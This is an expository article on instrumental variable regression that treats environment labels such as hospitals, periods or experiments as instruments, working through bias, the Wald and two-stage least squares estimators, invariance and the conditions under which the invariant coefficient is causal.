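# Instrumental variables as learning across environments: validity, causal effects and prediction under strong shifts

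## Confounding, instruments and environments

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is an outside source of variation that lets researchers estimate how one variable affects another when something they cannot observe influences both. Researchers first used the method in the 1920s to separate supply from demand, and much of the empirical work on natural experiments and policy changes now relies on it. A newer line of research in statistics uses data from several known environments, such as hospitals, countries, years or experiments, to find prediction rules that keep working in environments with no data yet. The two are connected because the label recording which environment a data point came from can serve as an instrument. Instrumental variable regression then amounts to searching for the coefficient that makes the average prediction error the same in every environment.

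### Structural equations and hidden confounding

An ordinary regression equation summarises how variables move together in some body of data. A structural equation describes how one variable arises from its causes, and it carries a commitment about what happens when someone interferes. In the linear case, with one predictor X and one outcome Y, it has the form

Y ← Xβ + everything else that affects Y.

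The arrow replaces the equals sign because the effect runs only from X to Y. Setting X one unit higher raises Y by β, the causal coefficient, while forcing Y up by one unit does nothing to X. With several predictors, each has its own coefficient, which is the change in Y from raising that predictor by one unit with the others held fixed. The assumption is that β stays the same however X came to have its value.

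The problem is that "everything else" may include variables that also affect X. Suppose X is years of schooling and Y is earnings. Some people are good at both studying and working, so they stay in school longer and would have earned well anyway. If the data contain no measure of this talent, it is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both the predictor and the outcome. Comparing people with more and less schooling then partly means comparing more and less talented people.

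A small artificial system shows how large the resulting error can be. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, use it to compare estimators:

- A is −1 or +1 with equal chance
- X ← A + H + noise
- Y ← X + 2H + noise

H is the hidden confounder. H and the two noise terms each have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of each other and of A. The causal coefficient is 1, the coefficient of X in the equation for Y. The numbers are invented, but X can still stand for schooling, Y for earnings and H for talent, with A marking two groups of people who got less or more schooling because of some outside circumstance.

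Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the b that minimises the average squared residual, where the residual is Y − Xb, on the pooled data. For centred variables such as these the answer is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). X is the sum of three independent terms with variance 1, so Var(X) = 3. The equation for Y gives

Cov(X, Y) = Var(X) + 2 Cov(X, H) = 3 + 2 = 5,

because H is the only thing X and H have in common. The OLS coefficient is therefore 5/3, two thirds too high.

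The excess has a general form. Write U for everything in the equation for Y apart from Xβ. Then

OLS coefficient = β + Cov(X, U) / Var(X).

OLS recovers the causal coefficient only if X is uncorrelated with U, and a hidden confounder usually makes them correlated. In the example, U is 2H plus noise and its covariance with X is 2. This gives a bias of 2/3, so OLS converges to 5/3 when the causal coefficient is 1. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

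### What an instrument has to satisfy

The economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger gave a well-known answer to the schooling question using people's birthdays. Fredriksson, Mörk and Svensson (2021) describe their method in *Popular information*, a text for lay readers on that year's Nobel prize in economics. Among men born in the United States in the 1930s, each additional year of education was associated with earnings about 7% higher, but the worry about talent applies to this figure. American pupils could leave school on turning 16 or 17, depending on the state, and all children born in the same calendar year started school on the same date, so those born early in the year reached the leaving age after less time in school. Angrist and Krueger found that people born in the first quarter had, on average, less education and lower incomes than people born in the fourth.

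Quarter of birth can stand in for an experiment here if it meets three conditions.

*Relevance* means that the instrument changes the predictor. Quarter of birth has to shift years of schooling, and it does in the data. With several predictors, the instruments have to move them in enough different directions to determine every coefficient.

*Exogeneity* means that the instrument is unrelated to the hidden confounders and to the outcome's noise. The time of year a person is born is largely random, so people born in January should be about as talented as those born in November.

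*Exclusion* requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through the predictor. It would fail if, for example, being among the oldest in a class made students more confident and that confidence raised their later earnings, regardless of how long they stayed in school.

If all three hold, the earnings gap between the two groups can only come from the schooling gap. Dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap then gives the effect of one more year of schooling, which Angrist and Krueger estimated at 9%.

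If talent inflates the raw association, the causal effect should be smaller than 7%, but the estimate was larger. Fredriksson and colleagues report the explanation that Angrist later worked out with Guido Imbens. When effects differ between people, the method measures the effect only among those whose behaviour the instrument changed, in this case the pupils who left school when the rule let them. Pupils who would have gone to university anyway contribute nothing to the estimate. The artificial example avoids this problem because everyone has the same β in the linear equations above, but real applications often have it.

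In that example, A satisfies all three conditions by construction. It enters the equation for X (relevance), it is independent of H and the noise (exogeneity), and it is absent from the equation for Y (exclusion). The mean of X is −1 in one group and +1 in the other, and Y has the same means because H averages zero in both groups. The gap between the groups is therefore 2 for both variables, and dividing the gap in Y by the gap in X gives the causal coefficient, 1. The same calculation in covariances is Cov(A, Y) / Cov(A, X) = 1/1.

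An analyst who isn't thinking about instruments might instead use A to adjust for group differences, a common practice, by subtracting each group's mean from X and Y and then regressing what is left of Y on what is left of X. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that this makes the population more homogeneous and can correct for differences between subpopulations. Here it makes the estimate worse. With A's influence removed, X becomes H + noise, with variance 2, and Y becomes 3H plus the noise from both equations. Their covariance is 3 + 1 = 4, so the coefficient is 4/2 = 2. The adjustment removes the variation in X that came from A, which was unrelated to H, so the confounder now accounts for half of the variance of X, up from a third.

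| Variation in X that the estimate uses | Variance of that part | Its covariance with Y | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (OLS) | 3 | 5 | 5/3 |
| Within groups only (A's influence removed) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Between groups only (A as instrument) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the sum of the other two, and the OLS coefficient is the average of their coefficients, with weights 2/3 and 1/3. OLS therefore combines a confounded comparison within groups with an unconfounded comparison between them. If A had a stronger effect on X, the comparison between groups would get more weight and the OLS coefficient would be closer to 1.

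### Several environments and the worst case

The same calculations would work if A indicated which of two sites a record came from instead of a quarter of birth. An environment is any known condition under which part of the data was collected. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) gives sites, time periods, experimental conditions and policy regimes as examples. We don't need to know what makes one environment different from another. *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (Schur, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) notes that data from several hospitals may come without any description of the hospitals, and that the hospital label alone can still serve as an instrument. The label must meet the same three conditions, and it would fail to do so if one hospital treated sicker patients or measured the outcome differently.

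Standard regression is meant to predict well on new data from the same mixture of sources. With data from several environments, the task becomes predicting well in environments that may not have been observed. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the examples of using data from ten countries to make predictions for all other countries, and using economic data divided into blocks of time to make predictions for future periods. The observed environments form a set E, and the environments where we want predictions form a much larger set F, most of which are unobserved.

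Bühlmann measures success by the worst case. For a candidate coefficient b, take the expected squared prediction error in each environment of F and keep the largest. That number is the worst-case risk of b, and the aim is to make it as small as possible:

minimise over b the maximum over e in F of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²],

where Xᵉ and Yᵉ are the predictor and outcome in environment e. The measure ignores how likely each environment is, so everything hangs on which ones go into F. If F contains only the training distribution, the best b is the OLS coefficient. Suppose instead that F contains every environment that changes the distribution of X, however drastically, without acting on Y directly or altering the mechanism that leads from X to Y. The best b is then the causal coefficient.

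The running example shows why. Suppose that in a new environment a constant t replaces A, so that X ← t + H + noise, while the equation for Y stays the same. This is a shift intervention, which adds an amount to a variable and leaves the equations otherwise unchanged. With b = 1 the residual is Y − X = 2H + noise. X drops out, so the expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5 for every t. With the OLS coefficient the residual still contains −(2/3)X, so the error depends on the shift. On the training data, where the shift is −1 or +1, the error is 11/3, or about 3.7, which is lower than 5. At t = 10 it is about 47.7, and it grows without limit as t increases.

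The causal coefficient therefore predicts worse on familiar data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues emphasize this because real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and protecting against impossible shifts sacrifices accuracy. Which b to prefer depends on how much the new environments differ from the old.

### From Wright's instruments to invariance

The dispute over prediction and causation dates back to the origins of instrumental variables. In 1914 the economist Henry Moore published statistical "laws of demand" computed from observed prices and quantities. For crops, price fell as quantity rose, as in the textbooks. For pig iron, price and quantity rose together, and Moore took this for a new kind of demand curve. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025) recounts the objection Philip Wright raised in a review of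 the book a year later. Wright noted that rainfall shifts the supply of crops but shifts the demand for pig iron, through its effect on business conditions, so Moore's upward-sloping curve was probably closer to a supply curve. He warned that iron producers would be disappointed if they trusted Moore's law and quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices.

Wright's solution appeared in 1928, in Appendix B of a book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. Every observed price and quantity is a point where a supply curve and a demand curve cross, and since both curves move, the points need not trace out either. Wright looked for something that moves only one of them. Weather shifts the supply of a crop and, by assumption, does not affect demand, so price changes caused by weather move buyers along a fixed demand curve. In modern notation, with price and quantity in logarithms, the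 responsiveness of demand to price is the covariance of quantity with the weather divided by the covariance of price with the weather. This is the same ratio that gave 1 in the running example, and it is defined only if the denominator is not zero, which is the relevance condition.

Some historians have credited the appendix to Philip's son Sewall, the geneticist, who had used the same arithmetic in a 1925 study of corn and hogs. Stock writes in *The History of IV Regression* that the 1925 study had no confounding to remove and OLS would have been enough. Stock and Francesco Trebbi compared the appendix statistically with the known writings of father and son, and found strong stylistic evidence that Philip wrote it. In a 2003 passage that Collier reproduces, they could not explain why econometricians ignored the breakthrough and had to reinvent it two decades later.

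By then the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had given a general account of why some relations survive change and others do not. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) imagines testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the top speed, good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but the relation would break down as soon as some working part of the car changed. The laws of thermodynamics and friction that govern the engine's parts would still hold. Haavelmo called such durable relations autonomous, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and treated autonomy as a matter of degree. The more changes in the rest of the system a relation survives, the more autonomous it is. The OLS coefficient of 5/3 has little autonomy, since it depends on the variances of A, H and the noise in X and on all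 four structural coefficients (those of A and H in the equation for X, and those of X and H in the equation for Y). The causal coefficient, that of X in the equation for Y, depends on none of these other quantities. Haavelmo had no procedure for finding autonomous relations and thought it took intuition and factual knowledge, calling it "an art".

Haavelmo argued that if a relation is causal, it stays fixed when other things change. Some seventy years passed before anyone seriously tried to reason in the other direction, from invariance to causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) proposed collecting data under different conditions, keeping every model whose predictions are equally accurate in all of them, and looking for the causes of Y among those models. Bühlmann suspects that the idea came so late because only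 today's large datasets make invariance easy enough to detect. The inference is also weaker in this direction, because the invariant models will include a causal one but may include others too. If the environments do not differ at all, every model is invariant.

Peters and colleagues worked mainly on the case without hidden confounders, where the whole distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same across environments. A hidden confounder breaks this invariance. In the running example, the best prediction of Y from X is 2X + 1 in the group with A = −1 and 2X − 1 in the group with A = +1, although the effect of X on Y is 1 in both.

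## Why environment labels work as instruments

The distribution of Y given X differs between the two groups of the running example, but the mean of Y − X is 0 in both. Instrumental variable regression with an environment label as the instrument is a way to find a coefficient with this weaker kind of invariance, that is, a b for which the mean of Y − bX is the same in every environment.

### From a label to equal mean residuals

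A label such as "hospital 3" needs a numerical code before it can enter a regression, and the standard code is a set of dummy variables. With m environments there are m columns A₁, …, Aₘ, and a record from environment k has a 1 in column k and a 0 in all the others. Centring column k means subtracting its average, πₖ, which is the share of records from environment k.

At the causal coefficient, a valid instrument is uncorrelated with the residual. The estimating equation is therefore E[A(Y − Xb)] = 0, with one equation for each column of A. Statisticians call this a moment condition. For column k, the left-hand side works out as

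E[(Aₖ − πₖ)(Y − Xb)] = πₖ × (mean residual in environment k − mean residual in the pooled data).

This is zero only if environment k has the same mean residual as the pooled data. If it is zero for every k, all environments have the same mean residual. That common value is 0 when X and Y are centred, as in the running example, and otherwise an intercept absorbs it. So the residual is uncorrelated with the instrument exactly when the average prediction error is the same in every environment.

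In the running example, X and Y both average −1 in one group and +1 in the other, so the mean residuals are −(1 − b) and 1 − b, which are equal only at b = 1. With the OLS coefficient of 5/3, they are +2/3 and −2/3, so the predictions are too low on average for the group with less schooling and too high for the group with more. OLS does not correct this because it only makes the residual uncorrelated with X.

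The m centred columns sum to zero, so one of them is redundant. Long, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Hidden Confounding using Instrumental Variables and Environments*, drop it and code m environments with m − 1 centred columns. Two environments therefore need only one column, such as the A of the running example, with its values −1 and +1. Any other pair of distinct numbers would give the same estimate. With three or more sites, though, a single column of site numbers (1, 2, 3, and so on) is a poor substitute for dummies, because it imposes an arbitrary order on the sites and supplies one equation instead of m − 1.

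### Regression on environment means

Two-stage least squares (2SLS), the standard instrumental variable estimator, first regresses X on the instruments and then regresses Y on the fitted values. With dummies as instruments, the fitted value for a record is simply the mean of X in its environment, X̄ₑ. The second stage then minimises the sum over all records of (Yᵢ − X̄ₑb)². Splitting each Yᵢ into its environment mean Ȳₑ and a deviation from that mean gives

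Σᵢ (Yᵢ − X̄ₑb)² = Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Ȳₑ)² + Σₑ nₑ(Ȳₑ − X̄ₑb)²,

where nₑ is the number of records in environment e. The first sum on the right does not involve b. Minimising the second is a regression of the environment means of Y on the environment means of X, with each environment weighted by its size. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, write the same estimator as a projection: multiply X and Y by a matrix that keeps only what A can predict, then run OLS. For dummies, that matrix replaces every value with its environment mean.

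If the environments are equally large, 2SLS is an ordinary unweighted regression on m pairs of averages. Schur and colleagues, in their work on many experiments with few repetitions, call this equivalence algebraically trivial but important. Researchers in several fields already average their data by experiment and run a regression on the averages, often without thinking of instruments. The derivation shows that they are estimating the causal coefficient if the experiments meet the conditions for an instrument and leave that coefficient unchanged.

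With one centred predictor the solution is

b = Σₑ nₑX̄ₑȲₑ / Σₑ nₑX̄ₑ².

This is a weighted average of the ratios Ȳₑ/X̄ₑ, with weights nₑX̄ₑ². *The Robust F-Statistic as a Test for Weak Instruments* (2023) likewise describes 2SLS on grouped data as a weighted average of one estimate per group. Large environments whose mean of X is far from the overall mean get the most weight. An environment whose mean is close to the overall mean contributes almost nothing, even if it has many records.

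With two environments, the fitted line passes through both points and its slope is the ratio of the mean differences:

b = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) / (X̄₁ − X̄₀).

This is the Wald estimator, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed fitting straight lines by comparing group averages. Angrist's *Grouped Data Estimation and Testing in Simple Labor Supply Models* generalised the method to estimate how labour supply responds to wages when recorded hourly wages contain errors. In the quarter-of-birth study, the earnings gap divided by the schooling gap is also a Wald estimate. In the running example, the points are (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), so the slope is 2/2 = 1. A third group with A = 4 would add the point (4, 4), on the same line. A plot of the individual records would show three clouds, each with a slope of 2, whose centres lie on a line of slope 1.

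### What averaging discards

Regression on means uses none of the variation within environments. In the running example this is two thirds of the variance of X, and it is the part that H contaminates. The group averages do not have this problem. Averaging the structural equation over environment e gives

Ȳₑ = X̄ₑβ + Ūₑ,

where Ūₑ is the average of everything else that affects Y, including the hidden confounder. Exogeneity and exclusion together make the expected value of Ūₑ the same in every environment. It therefore cancels when we compare environments, and only the effect of X is left. Talented people are still in the data, but each group has the same proportion of them.

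Adding the dummies as predictors does not remove confounding, because it keeps exactly the variation that 2SLS discards. This is the adjustment that gave a coefficient of 2. Bühlmann (2020), in *Rejoinder*, credits the statistician Vanessa Didelez with setting out the options (ignore A, adjust for A or project onto A) and warning that adjusting for a valid instrument can cause "amplification bias".

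Averaging within each environment reduces precision, since a million records from two hospitals become two points. The cancellation also requires many records in each environment, so that Ūₑ is close to its expected value. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, show that adding more environments does not remove the bias if the environments stay small.

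Reducing the data to means also has practical advantages. Peysakhovich and Eckles consider internet companies that run many A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. These companies usually store the group averages already, so an analyst can estimate causal effects from thousands of rows of averages instead of millions or billions of user records.

The means of X and Y need not come from the same individuals. Schur and colleagues describe laboratory work in which measuring gene or protein levels destroys the cell, so researchers have to measure growth on other cells. No record then contains both X and Y, so OLS is impossible. The regression on means still works, as long as both sets of cells went through the same experiments and the mean of X in each experiment is the same for both. Econometricians call this two-sample instrumental variable estimation.

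### How many environments are needed

One comparison between two environments gives one equation, which is enough for one coefficient. Suppose the running example has a second predictor, so that X₁ is the old X with coefficient 1, and X₂ has coefficient 3. The two groups differ by 2 in the mean of X₁ and, let us say, by 1 in the mean of X₂. The gap in Y is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and equal mean residuals require

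2b₁ + b₂ = 5.

The true pair (1, 3) solves this equation, but so does every other point on a line, including (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). A third environment helps if it shifts the predictors in a different proportion. If its predictor means differ from those of the first environment by 1 and 2, the gap in Y is 7 and the new equation is b₁ + 2b₂ = 7. Only (1, 3) solves both equations. If the means differ by 4 and 2, the new equation is the old one multiplied by two, so it rules out no solutions.

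In general, m environments give m − 1 independent comparisons, and p predictors have p unknown coefficients. Identification therefore requires at least p + 1 environments, and the shifts in the mean of X must span all p directions. Econometricians usually state the rule as "at least as many instruments as predictors". The two versions agree if one counts as instruments only the m − 1 independent columns that remain after centring.

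Experiments often change several predictors at once. Peysakhovich and Eckles imagine a video service that wants to know how watching different types of video affects its users. A test that promotes funny videos will also change how many serious or short videos people watch, which makes it a "fat hand" intervention. No single test can separate the effects of the different types, but a collection of tests can if they change the mix of videos in enough different ways.

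Even with enough environments, the shifts in the predictors can span too few directions. Pfister and Peters (2022), in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*, give an example with four instruments and four predictors that affect the outcome. Every instrument influences every predictor, but all the influence passes through three variables. The shifts therefore span three directions, and the data cannot determine the four coefficients.

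When the shifts span only k < p directions, the coefficients that satisfy the moment condition form a space of dimension p − k. Some individual coefficients may still be identified. If the two groups in the example above differed by 2 in X₁ and not at all in X₂, the equation would be 2b₁ = 2, so b₁ would be 1 and b₂ could take any value. Pfister and Peters prove that, in general, a coefficient is identified exactly when it takes the same value in every solution.

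The rule also relaxes if only a few predictors affect Y. Suppose only one of ten predictors has an effect and there are three environments. The two gaps in Y are then a fixed multiple of the two gaps in that predictor. Unless another predictor's gaps happen to be in the same ratio, no other predictor can explain Y on its own, and searching for the solution with the fewest nonzero coefficients will find the right one. Schur and colleagues show that recovering every possible set of s nonzero coefficients this way takes at least 2s instruments. Pfister and Peters assume there are no coincidental cancellations and find that, in favourable cases, as few as s are enough. Both results also assume that the effects are sparse, and the environment labels provide no evidence for this.

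### Continuous instruments

Wright used the weather as an instrument. Unlike an environment label, rainfall varies continuously, and it enters the moment condition as a single column of numbers. The condition is then weaker than requiring the mean residual to be equal at every level of rainfall. It rules out a linear trend of the residual in rainfall, but the mean residual could still be higher in very dry and very wet years than in normal ones.

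Sorting the years into dry, normal and wet turns rainfall into an environment label with three values, and the condition becomes that the mean residual is equal in all three. This adds an equation, which can identify a second coefficient only if the predictors respond to rainfall in differently shaped ways. If the mean of every predictor changes linearly with rainfall, all the shifts point in the same direction, and adding more categories will not identify a second coefficient.

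2SLS uses the same formula for discrete and continuous instruments. Methods that compare environments in pairs must be adapted to use continuous ones. Long and colleagues do this for the Causal Dantzig, an estimator that relies on changes in the covariances of X, whereas 2SLS relies on changes in its mean.

### Which labels qualify

A label can serve as an instrument only if neither the outcome nor the hidden confounder influenced it. The safest case is a randomised experiment, where chance assigns the label. Sites, periods and batches can also qualify, depending on why the predictor differs between them. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) gives an example that combines a randomised trial with several observational studies in which different proportions of patients received a treatment. The study label is an instrument if those proportions differ for outside reasons, such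 as geography, institutional habits or treatment protocols, and if the study affects the outcome only through the treatment.

Blocks of time have the advantage that nothing in the data can affect the date. They still violate exclusion if the outcome changes over time for reasons other than the predictor, as earnings do under inflation. Laboratory batches qualify as instruments if something about the batch changed the predictor itself. If only the calibration of the measuring device changed, the recorded X shifts but the true X and Y do not, so the mean residuals will differ across batches even at the causal coefficient.

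When nobody recorded the environments, analysts may try to construct them by clustering the data. Bühlmann allows this for invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, as long as the clustering does not use anything that the outcome affects. With a hidden confounder the restriction has to be tighter, because H affects X. In the running example, constructed labels can lead to poor estimates. Suppose that H and the noise terms are normally distributed, and an analyst without A splits the records by whether Y is above or below 0. The two groups differ clearly in X, so the label looks relevant, but the Wald estimator gives about 2.4. This is further from the truth than OLS, even though the mean residuals are equal across the two groups. Splitting the records by the sign of X gives about 1.63, close to the OLS value of 5/3.

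Principal components are not valid instruments, because they are functions of X and therefore not exogenous. They are the weighted combinations of the predictors that account for most of their joint variation. In genetics they often reflect the populations that people come from, which makes them look like environment labels. In the running example the only principal component is X itself, and using X as its own instrument reproduces OLS.

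Principal components can be used to adjust for a hidden confounder H. If H affects most of a large number of predictors, the leading components approximate it. Bühlmann describes them as a proxy for H, and the usual practice is to remove their influence from X and Y before the regression. Using them as instruments would do the opposite, keeping the part of X most closely related to H and discarding the rest.

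### Differences within and between data sets

The differences used so far are between labelled environments within one data set, where the means of both X and Y are known. A second kind of difference is between that whole data set and the data to which the prediction rule will later be applied. These new records have no outcomes yet and often no label that matches the old ones, so they cannot contribute an equation for b. Bühlmann and Ćevid model the two differences separately. In the training data, dummy variables record the environment, which shifts the means, while in the test data an unknown shift replaces the label's contribution.

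The boundary between the two depends partly on how the analyst organises the data. Bühlmann and Ćevid recall a demonstration by the statistician Bradley Efron, who trained a prediction algorithm on the earlier observations in a data set and tested it on the later ones. The error rate was very different from the average over many random splits, apparently because the later observations came from a different distribution. A random split mixes early and late records, which hides the change. Labelling the records by period turns this change into a difference between known environments, and if the periods meet the conditions for an instrument, that difference can help determine b. Keeping the hospital label when combining data from ten hospitals has the same effect. An eleventh hospital with no recorded outcomes is still a new environment, and the coefficient learned from the other ten will give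 the same mean residual there only if that hospital differs from them in ways the instrument conditions allow.

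## What must hold for the invariant coefficient to be causal

The instrument conditions determine exactly how environments, such as hospitals, may differ. The coefficient that equalises the mean residuals is the causal one if the environments differ only in those ways. If they also differ in other ways, such a coefficient often still exists, but it is usually not causal.

### The strong validity condition

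Let the outcome in environment e follow

Yᵉ ← Xᵉβ + g(Hᵉ, εᵉ),

where ε is the outcome's own noise and g describes how the hidden confounder and the noise enter. In the running example, g is 2H + ε. The environment label is a valid instrument in the strong sense if four things hold:

- The mean of X differs between environments, in enough directions to determine every coefficient (relevance).
- The function g is the same everywhere and has no term for the environment (exclusion).
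- H and ε have the same joint distribution in every environment (exogeneity).
- The causal coefficient β is the same in every environment.

Textbooks often leave the last condition unstated because they write one equation for one population, but it is a substantial assumption when the data come from ten countries.

None of this restricts how X arises. H can affect X strongly in one hospital and weakly in another, and Y can even affect X. Long and colleagues discuss the extreme case in which Y causes X and X has no effect on Y. In that case, an experiment that adds noise to X does not change the distribution of Y, which points to a causal effect of 0. The same holds for shifts in the mean. If Y is pure noise with variance 1 and X ← A + Y + noise, OLS gives 1/3, but the invariant coefficient is 0 because Y has the same mean in both groups.

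Equal mean residuals require less than the strong condition. At b = β the residual is U = g(H, ε), so the environments only have to agree on the mean of U. In the running example, talent H could vary more in one group than in the other. It could even raise earnings more in one group, with a coefficient of 3 instead of 2, because H averages zero in both groups and the extra term therefore averages zero too. Schur and colleagues study environments that change the outcome equation in this way in their work on outstrumental variable regression. The result depends on talent averaging zero. If it averaged 1, the same change would raise mean earnings by 1 in that group, and the invariant coefficient would be 3/2 instead of β.

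Researchers usually assume the stronger condition anyway, that U is independent of the label. The best argument for equal means is random assignment, which also makes the distributions of U equal. Statements about prediction error also need more than equal means. The causal coefficient has an expected squared error of 5 under every shift in X only because the variance of U stays at 5. If the variance of the outcome's noise doubles in a new environment, b = 1 is still the causal coefficient, but its expected squared error is 6.

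### Invariant but not causal

Suppose A also affects earnings directly, so that Y ← X + 2H + dA + noise. The group means of X are still −1 and +1, but those of Y are now −(1 + d) and 1 + d. The invariant coefficient is therefore 1 + d.

Suppose instead that A has no direct effect on earnings but shifts talent, with H ← aA + noise. The group means of X are then −(1 + a) and 1 + a, and those of Y are −(1 + 3a) and 1 + 3a. The invariant coefficient becomes

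(1 + 3a) / (1 + a) = 1 + 2a / (1 + a).

With a = 1/2 this is 5/3, which happens to equal the OLS coefficient in the original example. With a = −1/2 it is −1, so schooling appears to lower earnings.

In both cases the whole distribution of the residuals, not just the mean, is the same in the two groups. With d = 1/2 and b = 3/2, for example, the residual is 1.5H, minus half the noise in X, plus the noise in Y, so it doesn't depend on A. Bühlmann states more generally that, in linear systems where environments only shift the variables, a residual uncorrelated with A keeps the same distribution under every further shift in the directions that A produces. This holds whether or not b is causal.

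More data from the same two groups would not help, because a system with a valid instrument can generate exactly the same data. Consider

- X ← A + H₁ + H₂
- Y ← 1.5X + 1.5H₁ − 0.5H₂ + noise

with two independent hidden confounders, each of variance 1. This is the system with d = 1/2, rewritten so that the noise in X becomes a second confounder. A, X and Y have the same joint distribution in both versions. In one, the causal coefficient is 1 and A is an invalid instrument. In the other, the causal coefficient is 1.5 and A is valid. Only knowledge of how the groups came about can decide between them, although with more environments than this some violations do leave traces that a statistical test can find.

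*Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) explains that a method that allows the label to affect Y or H no longer identifies the causal coefficient. The invariant coefficient can still be useful for prediction, and Bühlmann calls the property it retains "diluted causality".

### How large the error is

With two environments and one predictor, averaging the outcome equation in each environment and taking the difference gives

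invariant coefficient = β + (Ū₁ − Ū₀) / (X̄₁ − X̄₀).

The error is the gap in the mean of U divided by the gap in the mean of X. A direct effect d makes the gap in U 2d and leaves the gap in X at 2, so the error is d. A shift in talent makes the gap in U 4a and the gap in X 2 + 2a, so the error is 2a/(1 + a).

With several environments and one centred predictor, the 2SLS coefficient is

β + Σₑ nₑX̄ₑŪₑ / Σₑ nₑX̄ₑ².

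The error now depends on whether U tends to be high in environments where X is high. With enough environments, direct effects that vary across them but are unrelated to the shifts in X cancel in the sum.

With several predictors, a single violation can make every coefficient wrong. In the earlier example with two predictors, the equations 2b₁ + b₂ = 5 and b₁ + 2b₂ = 7 had the solution (1, 3). If a direct effect adds 0.3 to the first gap in Y, the solution becomes (1.2, 2.9).

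A small violation biases the invariant coefficient most when the environments barely change X, because the gap in X is in the denominator. Suppose that X ← sA + H + noise, and that s varies while the direct effect of A on Y stays at d = 0.1 and the causal coefficient stays at 1.

| Effect of A on X (s) | 2SLS coefficient | OLS coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.91 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
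| 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.00 |

The 2SLS error is d/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks. The OLS error levels off because its denominator is the total variance of X, including the variance within groups. All values in the table assume unlimited data.

An invalid instrument can still be better than none. With s = 1, 2SLS is closer to the truth than OLS if d is between −1/2 and 1. Adjusting for A gives 2 for any d, because subtracting the group means also removes the direct effect, so 2SLS is closer to the truth than adjustment if d is between −1 and 1. The amplification bias that Didelez warned of therefore also occurs with instruments that are, in Bühlmann's phrase, "not too severely invalid".

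### Typical violations

In one example, the environments are hospitals, X is the dose of a drug, Y is the length of stay and H is the severity of the illness. Sicker patients get higher doses and stay longer. If the hospital with the higher average dose also admits sicker patients, a is positive and the estimate overstates how much the drug lengthens stays. If that hospital gives higher doses by protocol but admits milder cases, a is negative, and the error can reverse the sign of the estimate.

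Countries differ in institutions, such as taxes and collective wage agreements, that change earnings at any level of schooling. This is a direct effect of country on Y. Institutions can also change how much a year of schooling is worth, in which case the countries have no common β.

A trial repeated at several sites can remove the direct effects. If each site offers treatment at random, researchers can compare people with and without an offer at the same site and relate the gaps in Y to the gaps in X. This cancels anything that raises Y equally for everyone at a site, but it does not cancel differences in β. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness* (2024) gives an example from Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. If demand for skilled workers is higher at one of two sites, its graduates earn more, even when the two training centres are equally good. Comparing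 the untrained groups may not reveal this problem, because few young people in either group have the skills that employers would pay extra for.

The causal interpretation requires more assumptions when the offer can change several predictors at once. Reardon and Raudenbush (2013), in *Under What Assumptions Do Site-by-Treatment Instruments Identify Average Causal Effects?*, derive nine assumptions for this design, including that the predictors do not affect one another.

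Measurement can differ between periods. If a statistical agency starts counting bonuses as earnings in the later period, recorded earnings rise for people with the same schooling, even though nobody's income has changed. In the equations, this is the same as a direct effect of the period on Y.

*Selection into environments.* People often choose where they live, study or seek treatment, and the choice may depend on H. The label is then related to H even though it has no effect on H. Suppose that talent in the running example is normally distributed, and that 60% of people with above-average talent end up in the group with more schooling, compared with 40% of the rest. Mean talent is then about 0.16 in one group and −0.16 in the other, and the invariant coefficient is about 1.28. This fairly mild sorting produces an error more than 40% as large as that of OLS in the original example.

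### Randomised and found environments

If people are assigned to environments at random, talent and every other characteristic they bring with them have the same distribution in each environment. Random assignment therefore ensures exogeneity, but not exclusion, because the assignment may affect the outcome other than through the treatment.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) discuss the Vietnam draft lottery in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. The lottery assigned random numbers to dates of birth, and men with low numbers were first in line for conscription. Angrist had used the numbers as an instrument to estimate the effect of military service on later earnings. Although the numbers were random, they would be an invalid instrument if they affected earnings through anything other than service, for example if men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft.

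Decision-makers can be environments too. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) describe studies that use the assignment of cases to judges, doctors or patent examiners, some of whom are systematically more lenient than others. To estimate a patent's effect on a start-up, a researcher can use dummy variables for the examiners as instruments, like dummies for hospitals. Exclusion seems reasonable if examiners only grant or refuse patents, but it fails if some also give the firms useful advice.

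A label that the researcher did not assign, such as a country or a year, is not guaranteed to be exogenous either. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider two batches of gene measurements, where X and Y are the activities of two genes and H is the activity of a third, unobserved gene that regulates both. The batches may differ because something changed X, Y or H. They count 512 possible patterns of arrows among the four variables, allowing feedback but no arrows into the batch label. The batch acts on X alone in only an eighth of them. The researcher cannot tell from the label "batch 2" which pattern is right, and so has to know what happened in the laboratory.

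A budget-driven change in a hospital's dosing protocol is a better candidate for an instrument than an unexplained difference in average dose between hospitals, because whatever caused the unexplained difference may also have changed the patients or the outcome.

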